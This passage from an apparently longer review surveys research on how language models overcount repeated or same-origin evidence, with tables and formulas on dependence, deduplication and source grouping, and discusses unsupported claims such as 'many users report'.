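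Gemini Pro had accepted 64% of the claims when it saw one report. If it had counted the three reprints as one report, it should have accepted about as many, but it rejected them all. The note also led it to reject true claims. Throughout, the models accepted true claims at nearly the same rate as false ones, because nothing in the reports distinguished them.

Letting the models answer "Unsure" removed much of this oddity. Gemini Pro then accepted 11% of the false claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. With the note, it answered "Unsure" every time, a more reasonable response to a single unverified story. For phi4, acceptance rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies. Forcing a choice therefore exaggerated how readily Gemini Pro, but not phi4, accepted a single report. Repetition had a large effect on both models even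 when they could answer "Unsure".

Tests that use claims about invented people probably overstate how susceptible models are on familiar subjects. When the false claim contradicted a fact the model was likely to know, three copies raised phi4's acceptance from 7% to 24% and Gemini Pro's from 6% to 16%. Acceptance was similarly low for true updates to old facts. Given three copies, Gemini Pro accepted only 11% of them, so a model that rejects repeated falsehoods may also be slow to accept real changes.

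### Recognising a shared trial and acting on it

Two medical papers can have different titles, authors and results sections and still report on the same patients. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models count such papers as separate evidence. They built 14 sets of tests, each around one medical claim, and checked trial registrations and publication records to determine which papers came from the same trial.

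One claim is that the drug erenumab makes migraines less frequent. The model starts with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers can then give it two more papers, a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial called ARISE.

In the recognition task, the model receives both further papers and must pick the one that adds independent evidence. The aggregation task takes place in a separate conversation, where the model receives the STRIVE report and only one of the further papers, then assesses how well the evidence supports the claim. Its response includes a field for marking independent corroboration. The researchers count an error if the model marks the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration.

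Five of the 14 sets test shared origin on its own. GPT-5.5 gave these results:

| Subject | Picked the independent trial | Marked the same-trial paper as independent | Same, when told to group by study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erenumab for migraine | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Dupilumab for asthma | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Empagliflozin for kidney disease | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
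| Early treatment of HIV | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Immunotherapy with chemotherapy for lung cancer | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-5.5 could tell that two papers came from one trial when asked directly, but it usually did not take this into account when weighing the evidence. It handled exact duplicates correctly in all 45 attempts across nine sets of tests. When three bloggers retell one owner's story in their own words, their posts are more like papers from one trial than exact copies.

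The last column shows the results when the model was instructed to group papers by trial before judging them. It also received labels identifying each trial and a reminder that several reports of one study are not separate studies. GPT-5.5 stopped making the error and still credited the trials that were independent. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error in all five attempts on both subjects, with or without the instruction.

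The wording of the two prompts may explain part of the gap. The recognition prompt included the rule that a follow-up or secondary analysis of the same study does not count as independent. The ordinary aggregation prompt did not define "independent", and a model might reasonably have taken it to mean a separate publication. In a further test on the kidney disease papers, stating the general rule reduced GPT-5.5's errors from five out of five to none. Qwen3-4B still made the errors when given the rule, so a missing definition can't explain every case.

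The fractions also make the study look larger than it is. The attempts repeat the same input, so "5 of 5" means the model was consistent about one pair of papers, not that it failed on five pairs. Many of the smaller models' responses were unusable, including more than a quarter of those from Gemma and Llama. Five subjects are enough to show that the gap exists in GPT-5.5, but not to estimate how often doctors or patients would encounter it.

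A related study, *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), varies whether reports share an origin and how many speakers repeat them. The study found, according to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), that models can recognise signs of shared origin or reliability without using them.

### When repetition adds little

Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) report the clearest contrary result in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. They put 1,900 short questions about fictional events to four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and gave them up to five documents that all supported the right answer. The documents were exact copies, paraphrases of one text, or texts from different genres: news, blogs, social media, corporate pages and encyclopedia entries.

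| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53% | 53% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 66% | 67% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 72% | 72% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69% | 68% | 68% | 80% |

The figures are shares of correct answers. Copies and paraphrases made little difference, though five copies slightly lowered the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Texts from different genres raised every model's accuracy.

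The results from Ross and colleagues fit with the others because their task was different. They asked what the documents contained, and none of the documents disagreed. A model that fails to find a name in a text won't necessarily find it in a second copy. Naphade measured whether documents could change an existing answer, Schuster and colleagues made documents contradict one another, and Metales and colleagues asked whether a claim was true. Repetition seems to matter much more when a model has to decide whether to accept a claim than when it only has to find one.

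Encyclopedia entries explain much of the improvement that Ross and colleagues attribute to diversity of genre. Models found the answer far more easily in these entries than in social media posts, and a set with all five genres always includes one. In a separate comparison on a larger set of 2,756 questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 85% correctly with one encyclopedia entry alone and 88% with five genres, while Gemma answered 82% correctly with the entry alone and 80% with five genres.

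The researchers tried to rule out easier wording as the explanation by repeating the test with documents that never stated the answer in the expected words. The five genres still raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 42% to 65%. But an answer can be easier to work out from one text than from another even when neither contains the exact phrase, so the gain could still come from having one clear document in the set rather than from variety.

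For the Norvane, the result suggests that the three blog posts would hardly help a model find out what the owner reported. It does not rule out that the posts would change the model's answer to "does it leak?"

### Newer models and ordinary answers

Most of the models in these tests are small, old or both. Neither Naphade nor Schuster and colleagues used a model newer than 2025, and Ross and colleagues used none above 12 billion parameters. The strongest models in the experiments above, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also made the best use of information about shared origins, which is some reason to expect their successors to do better.

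Shao and colleagues tested four models from late 2026 on artificial puzzles in which several reports share a source and the prompt states how closely they depend on it. When told to count only the earliest report from each source, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the probability that this rule implies in all 744 puzzles of one type, while GPT-6 Luna did so in 165. The best models can therefore follow an instruction to count each source once, but the rule may still give the wrong weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most models respond to at least some forms of dependence between sources, and that the effect of repeated evidence depends on the model's state when the evidence arrives.

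A search assistant usually has much less help, because the blog posts about the Norvane may not mention the owner's comment and nobody labels the passages with their common source. A model that can use such a label may still fail to work out from the pages alone that the passages share a source.

The answer format of the tests also matters. Naphade et al., Metales et al. and Schuster et al. asked models to choose between fixed answers, Krishna et al. asked them to fill in a form with set fields, and Ross et al. asked for the shortest correct answer. A search assistant writes sentences, so it can report the single leak without deciding whether the Norvane 200 leaks in general. None of the five studies measured how often a model does this.

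## What several reports from one origin are worth

Someone who knows that three bloggers copied one owner's comment can safely ignore the blog posts. The right weight is less obvious when reports share only part of their background. Suppose three technicians at one laboratory each test a different Norvane 200 with the same slightly faulty moisture sensor. All three results may be wrong in the same direction, but we still learn more from three tests than from one, and statisticians have a formula for how much more.

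### Measurements with a shared error

Take *k* measurements of the same quantity. Their errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and have the same variance σ², and any two errors have the correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if ρ is 1, they are identical. The average of the measurements then has the variance

σ² × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] ÷ *k*

The average of *n* independent measurements has the variance σ² ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent measurements that would be just as informative:

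*n* = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

Shao and colleagues credit this result to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. When ρ is 0.3, three measurements are worth 3 ÷ 1.6, or 1.875 independent ones. A hundred are worth 3.26, and no number of them can be worth more than 1 ÷ ρ, or 3.33. When ρ is 1, any number of measurements is worth one.

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a language-model agent read invented documents and report an estimate from each, then combined the reports as if they were independent. The resulting range contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because each extra report narrowed the range without making the estimate more accurate. That is close to the rate of about 27% expected from 32 exact copies, which would make a 95% range nearly six times too narrow. When Bara kept the number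 of reports fixed but raised the number of documents behind them to 16, treating the reports as independent no longer did any detectable harm.

Asking the same model to read a document again also helps less than it seems to. In Bara's experiment, errors in repeated readings had a correlation of about 0.72. By the formula, five readings reduce the reading error about as much as 1.3 independent readings would. Rereading can't correct a mistake in the document itself.

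### Yes-or-no reports

The formula is exact for numerical measurements with normal errors, but a claim like "the Norvane 200 leaks" is either true or false. Shao and colleagues worked out the equivalent for yes-or-no reports. In their model, each source has an answer, which may be wrong. Each report usually repeats its source's answer but sometimes reverses it by mistake. Taken alone, each report is right 65% of the time.

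The correlation between two reports from one source being correct measures how dependent they are. At 0, the reports err independently even though they are attributed to the same source. At 1, they always agree, so a second report adds nothing.

The sums are easiest in log-odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A report that is 65% reliable multiplies the odds by 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86, which adds 0.619 to the log-odds. If the claim was as likely as not beforehand, the log-odds start at 0. Three agreeing reports from one source then give these results:

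| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Log-odds (worth × 0.619) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 1.857 | 6.41 to 1 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.054 | 2.87 to 1 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.789 | 2.20 to 1 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.619 | 1.86 to 1 | 65.0% |

The second row shows where such a figure comes from. At a dependence of 0.3, the source's reading is right with probability 0.749, and each report reverses it with probability 0.199. Three reports of "yes" can arise in two ways: the reading was "yes" and all three reports repeated it, or the reading was "no" and all three reversed it. So

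P(three yes | true) = 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

P(three yes | false) = 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

The ratio of the two is 2.87, and its natural logarithm is 1.054. Dividing that by 0.619, the logarithm for a single report, gives the combined worth of the three reports, which is about 1.70 independent reports. The first counts in full, the second adds 0.527 of a report and the third adds 0.176. At a dependence of 0.6, the second adds 0.243 and the third adds 0.031.

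The formula for normal errors gives slightly higher values in the middle rows, 1.875 and 1.364, so it is a fair approximation for yes-or-no reports.

The last row applies to the Norvane blog posts. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine has a 50% chance of having a leaking fault, and that an owner's comment is right about this 65% of the time. A careful reader should be 65% confident of the fault after reading the comment, and still 65% confident after reading the three posts, because they only retell it. A reader who mistook the four passages for reports from four independent owners would multiply the odds by 1.86 four times and arrive at 92.2%.

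The mistake persists when other evidence arrives. Suppose the laboratory test counts as a single opposing report of the same reliability, which probably understates the value of testing ten machines. It cancels the comment, so the right answer returns to 50%, while the reader who counted four owners is still at 86.5%.

Bara calls a report like these blog posts an "epistemic Sybil", after the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network poses as many. He defines it by the condition

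I(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0

Here Θ is the truth, *R* is the set of reports the system already has and *Z* is the new report. The condition means that, given *R*, *Z* contains no further information about Θ. A report can meet this condition without anyone intending it, even if its wording is completely new. If one of the bloggers had tried a Norvane before writing, though, that post would contain some evidence of its own and would not meet the definition.

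### Telling a model to count each source once

Shao and colleagues tested a simple remedy by instructing their four models to use only the earliest report from each source. Each of the 2,976 puzzles had two sources with three reports each, and there were 744 puzzles at each of the four levels of dependence. For each puzzle, the model gave the probability that a hidden statement was true, once with the instruction and once without.

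The researchers generated the puzzles themselves, so they could calculate the correct probability for each one. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct probability.

| Model | Error without instruction, dependence 0 | Error with instruction, dependence 0 | Change due to instruction, dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 | 0.044 | none |
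| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 0.044 | none |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 | 0.043 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 | 0.065 | −0.003 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect without help. Because they followed the instruction to count one report per source so closely, it moved them away from the right answer. At dependence 0, all six reports are independent evidence, and the instruction discards four of them. If all six reports are "yes" and the statement had a 50% prior probability, the right probability is 97.6%, but counting one report per source gives 77.5%. An average squared error of 0.044 is a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

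Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level of dependence. At full dependence, it treated three copies as nearly three separate reports. The instruction cut its error there from 0.031 to 0.001 and also improved its answers when dependence was 0.6, but made them worse at 0 and 0.3.

GPT-6 Luna often repeated the puzzle's starting probability. The instruction improved its answers at dependence 0, even though Luna gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 puzzles where that answer differed from the starting probability. A developer who checked only whether models followed the instruction would therefore rank these four models in the wrong order at dependence 0. Shao and colleagues recommend running the system with and without the instruction on questions with known answers, and comparing how far its probabilities are from the truth.

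They also tried a softer note, in which they told the model that copies add nothing and that it should neither overcount nor undercount different reports from one source. The note rarely did harm, but it barely helped Haiku, the model that most needed correction. At full dependence, it reduced Haiku's error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the blunter instruction.

All these answers relied on prompts that identified the sources and the copies and gave the reliability of each report and the exact strength of dependence. Web pages don't state how strongly they depend on one another. With the exact strength of dependence, Opus and Sol both matched the right answer in all 998 puzzles. When the researchers replaced it with one of four verbal levels, Opus matched the right answer in 319 puzzles and Sol in 435. Some loss was unavoidable, because the exact answer can't be calculated without the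 numbers.

### The same words in one record or four

The way a system divides a source's text also affects how much that source counts. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* tested this on disputed claims and questions, using four open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model 160 words supporting one side, either as one record or as four 40-word records, with the words in the same order.

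Across the four models and two collections of questions, splitting text from one document into four records raised the probability of the supported answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four different sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

Part of this effect may come from formatting, because four records add 43 to 63 tokens of labels and separators. In a stricter version, the researchers always gave the model six labelled slots and changed only whether the text filled one slot or was spread over four. The effect had the same direction in all 16 comparisons, but it shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points, and in four comparisons it was too close to zero to be sure of.

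A further test, using invented products, gave mixed results. Four short texts in different genres all repeated the facts of one advertising brief. Presenting them as four records rather than one raised the advertised product's probability by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. Merging four texts with separate origins reduced their influence in three models and increased it slightly in Qwen3-8B. The slight increase in Qwen3-8B is an average over two orders that had large, opposite effects. Keeping the independent texts apart helped their side by 41 points in one order and hurt it by 50 in the reverse order.

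The size of the effect is therefore unpredictable, at least in small models, but the effect still matters for any company that cuts its documents into passages, because passage length partly determines how much each document influences the answer. If the system cuts a long forum thread into four passages and leaves the laboratory's report whole, it may have given the thread more influence before the model starts to write.

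Instructions helped little here too. Four copies of one passage shifted the choice between the two answers by 9 to 52 points across six models. When the researchers labelled the copies and told the model to count each source once, the shift shrank by 11 points at most, and for some models it grew slightly. Removing the copies before the model received them eliminated the shift, because the prompt was then identical to the original.

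### Why text alone cannot always reveal a shared origin

To remove or group copies, a system needs information about which documents share an origin, and the documents do not always contain it. Suppose three forum comments all read "Mine leaked once after I moved house". They might come from three owners who each had a leak and described it in the same words, or from one owner whose comment was copied by two other accounts. A program that receives only the text gets the same input in both cases and has to return the same grouping, so it is wrong in one of them. If such comments are 65% reliable, the right confidence would be 86.5% in the first case and 65% in the second.

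*Record Grouping* states that a program can always recover the origins from text if and only if different arrangements of origins never produce identical text. Bara proves a related result about beliefs, that no method using only the reports can always give the right degree of confidence.

These proofs rule out a method that always works, but a program can still make good guesses. Copied pages often contain a credit, a link, or an odd phrase that two writers are unlikely to invent separately, such as the "completion of the user journey" in the pages about Google's supposed "Perspective" update. Publication dates and shared ownership also help, though a model that receives only the text of passages usually has neither.

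Wording alone can be a poor guide to whether reports share an origin. Bara varied the wording of reports separately from their number of true origins, then ran a program that groups similar reports. Changing the wording altered the number of groups by 1.43 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of origins altered it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Metales and colleagues found the same limit with news articles. Their detector, which compares sequences of five words, caught 92% of reprints that had lost their opening line, agency credit and last third, but it missed every machine-rewritten article. They then measured the share of people, places and organisations in a report that did not appear in an earlier similar one. This separated machine rewrites from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, but it recognised only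 17% of real articles that derived from the same source. People who rework a story evidently add and drop names in ways that a model told to keep every fact does not.

In *Record Grouping*, by contrast, a program that compares the meaning of sentences grouped all the advertising texts correctly, while two methods that compare wording missed every shared origin. The researchers rightly describe this as only a check on their controlled material, because their texts from one origin all repeated the same three facts and the independent texts contained different ones. On the open web, two independent tests of the same dishwasher may well report the same fact.

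Evaluations of search agents also face this difficulty. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) checks the number of sources and their independence in separate steps. An answer passes the first step if at least two sources support its main claim, so the owner's comment and one blog post would be enough. Separating the steps is sensible because sources are easy to count, but the documents may not show whether they are independent.

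### Removing, grouping and discounting

Shao and colleagues calculated how far several simple rules would be from the right answers to their puzzles if a program applied them perfectly. The figures are again average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0.0000 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count only the first report from each source | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
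| Count each source's majority view once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0.0000 |
| Delete repeated sentences | 0.0343 | 0.0258 | 0.0233 | 0.0182 |
| Discount overlapping reports | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |

Counting each source's majority view once does at least as well as any other rule in the table unless the reports are fully independent. It also does much better than keeping only the first report, which may be the wrong one. The comparison covers only puzzles with two sources, three reports from each and one level of reliability.

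Removing duplicates is the easiest remedy to build, but the table shows its weakness. In half the puzzles, every report used the same sentence, so the rule deleted reports that agreed independently. In the other half, every report was worded differently, so the rule deleted nothing.

Filtering out suspected copies can still be worth doing where copying is common. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and gave a model only one report from each group of suspected copies, which they identified using both their word-sequence detector and the test for new names. The filter reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from between 57% and 67% to 9% when the false reports were copies and 14% when they were rewrites. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount. The filter also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for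 Llama.

The filter worked less well when the rewriter added invented details. Phi4 then accepted 34% of the false claims, because the program treats a made-up name as evidence of separate reporting. The filter also cannot catch outlets that agree on a false story and each write their own version, and it can delete articles that were never copies. In a sample of 150 pairs that the word-sequence detector had matched, 27 shared only standard text such as a login notice or a paywall message. Ignoring lines that recur across many articles removed most of these false matches.

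**Grouping by origin** keeps more of the evidence than showing only one document from each origin. *Record Grouping* recommends putting all passages from one origin into a single record and deleting only exact repeats. Two documents with the same origin can draw different details from it, as two papers about one clinical trial often do. If the first blogger had interviewed the owner and learned that a hose had come loose, the grouped record would include that detail, while a system that showed only one document might omit it.

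Reports also have to be grouped by origin separately for each claim. A blogger may have copied the story about the leak but personally measured how loud the machine is. That post shares an origin with the comment on leaks, but it is an independent source on noise. A system that labels whole pages as copies would discard the measurement.

**Discounting** avoids a choice between counting a report fully and not at all. *Consensus Is Not Evidence* (2026), an anonymous conference submission that Shao and colleagues describe, reduces a report's weight according to how much its sources overlap with those of other reports. In their adaptation, each report counts as

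1 ÷ (1 + 2 × overlap)

A report's overlap goes up by 1 for every other report from the same source. If a source has three reports, each has an overlap of 2 and counts as one fifth of a report, so together they count as 0.6. That is too low even for exact copies, which should add up to one. At a dependence of 0, the correct total would be three. This test does not show how well the original method works, because its designers built it for partial overlap between sets of documents, but it shows that a discount can easily overcorrect.

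The formula *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] never falls below one, so using it avoids that mistake. It requires a value for ρ, though, which the search results don't include. A developer could estimate ρ from past cases with known outcomes, if there are enough of them.

Telling a model where its documents came from can also overcorrect. *Copies or Sources?* (Shao et al., 2026) found that such statements made models give slightly less weight to distinct documents too, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. For comparison, one report of 65% reliability is worth 0.62.

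### Showing disagreement by source

A system can avoid some of these choices by showing the user how the evidence divides. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that does this. The system searches Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for both a claim and its negation, so that it has a chance of finding evidence on both sides. A language model then judges the claim, and the system reports the model's confidence separately for each collection.

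For the dishwasher, a search for "the Norvane 200 does not leak" might find the laboratory test that a search for leaks had missed. In Biswas and Uzuner's tests on one collection of disputed political and social claims, adding the negated search raised all five models' accuracy with Google results by 1 to 4 percentage points. The gains might be larger with better negations. One of their examples turns "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which restates the claim.

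The system also removes duplicates, but its formula, read literally, keeps only the sentences that just one of the two searches found. It would therefore discard a sentence that both searches found instead of keeping one copy, and that sentence could well be the most relevant one.

Combining the three collections before judging the claim helped four of the five models on scientific claims, but on LIAR, a set of political claims, all five did 9 to 12 percentage points worse than with Google alone. Wikipedia and PubMed probably contain little about politicians' recent statements, so the extra passages may have distracted the models with irrelevant material.

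Showing the collections separately at least lets a user notice that PubMed and Google lead to different verdicts. But the collections are not origins, since a news article that Google finds may summarise a study that PubMed also contains, and the two would then appear to be sources that agree. To show real agreement, the system would have to list the owner and the laboratory separately, which requires identifying which sources copied which.

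## How one comment becomes "many users"

A system may correctly work out that three bloggers copied one owner's comment that the Norvane 200 leaks, and still write "many users report" a leak. Phrases such as "users report", "experts agree" and "it is widely known" are claims about how many people hold a view, and they can be false even when the view is true. If only one owner has reported a leak, "many users report" is false whether or not the Norvane leaks.

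### What such a phrase needs behind it

To justify a phrase like "many users", a writer needs to know how many distinct people hold the view, what share of the sample they make up, and how people came to be in the sample. The table shows what some common phrases would require.

| Phrase | What it claims | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| "One owner reports" | One person described it | The comment itself |
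| "Users report" | At least two people had the experience | Comments by different owners, each about their own machine |
| "Many users report" | A large number, by some standard | A count of distinct owners, and a total to compare it with |
| "Most users report" | More than half | A survey of owners that did not pick them because of a leak |
| "Experts agree" | Few or no specialists dissent | A survey of specialists, or a statement by a body that represents them |
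| "It is widely known" | Most people, or most people in a field, know it | A survey of what they know |

The Norvane answer has almost none of this. Its six passages all describe one owner's experience, so the share of owners who had a leak is one out of one, and we can't use that to estimate how common leaks are among owners in general. The laboratory's result does have a total, since it tested ten machines and none leaked. But even if a quarter of all Norvanes leaked, a test of ten would find no leak about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

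The comments that reach the model are also an unrepresentative sample of owners' experiences. People are more likely to write about a dishwasher that has leaked than about one that works. Suppose 20,000 people own a Norvane and 1% of the machines leak. If one in ten owners with a leak posts about it, there are 20 posts about leaks. If one in a thousand of the other owners posts something, there are about 20 posts from them too. Half the posts then describe a leak, although 99% of the machines don't leak. A search for "Norvane 200 leak" makes the sample even less representative because it selects posts about leaks.

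In this example, "many users report leaks" would be defensible because 20 different people reported one, but it could still mislead readers into thinking that leaks are common. Removing copies therefore solves only part of the problem. An assistant rarely knows how many people own a product, but it can say how many reports it found and where, without suggesting how common the fault is.

### Counting opinions in reviews

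The audits of search assistants described earlier count unsupported claims but don't give a separate error rate for claims about how many people agree. The closest measurements come from opinion summarisation, in which software condenses many reviews or comments. They show how well systems count opinions, which is only part of what we need to know to judge a claim about "many users" in a search answer.

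Before today's chat assistants, Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues at IBM developed key point analysis, which reduces a collection of arguments to a short list of points and weights each point by the number of arguments that match it. Experts wrote the points in earlier versions. In *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (2020), the team's software extracted them automatically, with results comparable to a human expert's. The team also tried the method on municipal surveys and user reviews.

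Three years later, a researcher at NEC Laboratories America measured how common the opinions in a summary are. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, noted that earlier evaluations treated a summary as faithful if even one review supported it. By that standard, "the Norvane 200 leaks" could pass on the strength of one comment. Malon's alternative counts the reviews that imply each statement:

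prevalence = total matches between reviews and statements ÷ (number of reviews × number of statements)

A statement scores zero if it repeats an earlier one or if it would be true of anyone who bought the product. Suppose six of eight reviews imply that the Norvane is quiet and one implies that it leaks. A summary with these two statements scores (6 + 1) ÷ (8 × 2), or 0.44. Adding "I own this dishwasher" lowers the score to 7 ÷ 24, or 0.29, because the new statement adds nothing to the numerator but raises the denominator to 8 × 3.

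Malon applied the measure to 32 Amazon products with eight reviews each.

| Type of summary | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.22–0.24 |
| Sentences picked at random from the reviews | 0.18–0.19 |
| Four summarisation systems | 0.18–0.20 |
| Sentences picked for their high prevalence | 0.47 |

On the automatic score, summaries written by people did only slightly better than random sentences. In a separate check, crowdworkers compared each statement in one set of human summaries with each review, and judged that the review mostly implied the statement in 627 of 1,920 pairs. On average, between two and three of the eight reviews supported a statement that readers might take as the general opinion.

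The four systems are now only of historical interest. The 0.47 may also be somewhat inflated, because the program chose sentences using the same automatic classifier that later scored them and could have benefited from its mistakes. The classifier reached 80% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on matching and non-matching pairs) against the crowdworkers' judgments.

A high prevalence score is not always desirable. Malon points out that a shopper may want to know about a rare danger, such as a product catching fire, which a summary of common opinions could omit. A summary can include the warning without suggesting that fires are common by giving the number of reports, as in "One of 200 reviewers reported a fire."

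### Summaries that give a number

*QQSUM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers shoppers' questions with opinions and the number of comments that express each one. One example reads "23 comments praise that the headphone is very comfortable for long hours". The system retrieves comments relevant to the question and groups those that express the same opinion. A language model then writes one point for each group, and the number in that point is the size of the group.

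The researchers tested it on eight questions from each of 17 Amazon product categories, using products with about 70 reviews each. They used GPT-4o mini to determine which comments actually matched each point, then compared that count with the one in the summary. In the table, PAKPA is an earlier system for summarising reviews. The prompted models received a few worked examples and had to do the matching and counting themselves.

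| System | Matches that were correct | Matching comments found | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQSUM, with Mistral-7B | 69% | 87% | 4.2 |
| PAKPA | 76% | 52% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, prompted | 75% | 20% | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 50% | 21% | 19.1 |

An average error of 16.6 comments is large, given that a typical point in the human-checked training examples had only about six matching comments, though the counts in the test may have been higher. Grouping the comments before writing seems to have helped a great deal. The same small model, Mistral-7B, had an average error of 19.1 when prompted and 4.2 with the full method. But the full method also included training on 34 examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

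The paper reports "up to 67.12% improvement in quantification performance" over PAKPA. That figure matches the rise in the share of matching comments found, from 52% to 87%, but a smaller share of the matches were correct, and the error in the count fell by only about 37%.

This test shows that a prompted model's number is unreliable, but we can't tell from it whether models usually overstate or understate agreement. The measure ignores direction, so if the correct number is 20, writing 5 is as large an error as writing 35. GPT-4-Turbo also missed four fifths of the matching comments, which would tend to make its count too low if it based that count on the comments it matched. Newer models may well count better than GPT-4-Turbo.

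*ARQUSUMM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in threads from Reddit, Stack Exchange and the comment pages of the New York Times. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to group equivalent claims and summarise them with their reasons. By GPT-4o mini's judgement, 73% to 83% of GPT-4.1's matches were correct, but GPT-4.1 found only 15% to 25% of the matching claims. The researchers' own system, which groups claims and reasons in separate steps, found 38% to 56%. A count from either system would leave out many of the people who made the same point.

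The paper opens with a typical case of agreement reported without a count: "Most commenters agree that the Saris Bones 3 is the best bike rack". The versions with numbers show reasons or points backed by two or three comments. The researchers used this comparison as an illustration and did not measure how often summaries contain such an error.

*QuaLLM* (2024) worked at a much larger scale, using a language model to extract concerns from 65,377 forum posts and about 1.4 million comments, classify them and measure how common each was. Its developers checked each stage separately against reference data. The stage that measured prevalence scored 0.82, but the stage that extracted concerns scored only 0.55 for factuality. Many of the extraction errors were concerns that appeared in the posts but had little to do with the subject, AI and algorithmic decisions. The classification stage removed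 most of them before the final analysis. Otherwise, the later stages could have counted accurately and still produced misleading totals.

A count of comments can also exceed the number of people who wrote them. In *QQSUM*, a comment is roughly a sentence, and the average review contained about six of them. A reviewer who complains about a leak in three sentences could add three to the total. If the three Norvane bloggers posted their stories as reviews, the system would have no basis for treating them as copies, and "4 comments say that it leaks" would be an accurate count of comments about one owner's experience. Before reporting "four users", a system has to group comments by author and remove the authors who are only repeating someone else.

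### When the claim is that experts agree

A statement that "scientists agree" usually rests on published papers, and a paper is an even less direct guide to what a whole field believes than a review is to what owners think. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can work out the accepted scientific position from the literature. They collected 718 claims from five specialist-maintained databases in molecular biology, nuclear physics and astronomy. One claim, labeled as refuted, is that the protein CSK directly activates another protein, SRC.

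The first comparison used 406 claims about interactions between molecules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to label each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. The table includes two averages calculated from the paper's separate results for the two biology databases.

| What the model had to work with | Answers that matched the label |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its training | about 55% |
| One abstract from the experts' references | 60.3% |
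| Five abstracts found by a search | 52.2% |
| Repeated searches and a running record of the evidence | about 78% |

A program that always answered "supported" would have matched 222 of the 406 labels, or 54.7%. Using a single abstract picked by experts was only slightly better, and using five abstracts from one search was slightly worse. Repeated searching, which the researchers' own system, ProClaim, uses, helped much more. The general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex, which can also search repeatedly, came close to ProClaim's result on these claims.

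Ai and colleagues found that, with abstracts, the model answered "refuted" too often because it treated a lack of explicit support as evidence against the claim. A user would then read that a well-established interaction had been disproved, which is just as wrong as an invented consensus. The result doesn't show that models invent scientific agreement, but it does suggest that an assistant shouldn't write "scientists agree" or "scientists reject" after one quick search.

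The labels are based on curators' decisions and the number of supporting publications, not on a count of scientists. In the largest database, which supplied 305 of the claims, a claim counts as supported if the curators added it in the 2025 release and at least two publications back it. As described, the rule does not require the publications to report separate experiments. In another database, at least five papers must agree. Curators know their field and may well have considered where the papers came from, so these are sensible labels for a test. But they record the decisions of a few specialists, so "the database's curators accept this interaction" would be more accurate than "experts agree".

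The same wording works in other fields. The NASA Exoplanet Archive, for example, lists some objects as confirmed planets and others as false positives. An assistant can report that the archive lists an object as a confirmed planet, which the reader can check, without making a claim about what astronomers in general think. As evidence of wider agreement, it can cite a professional body's statement or a survey of specialists, if one exists.

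### A reported case

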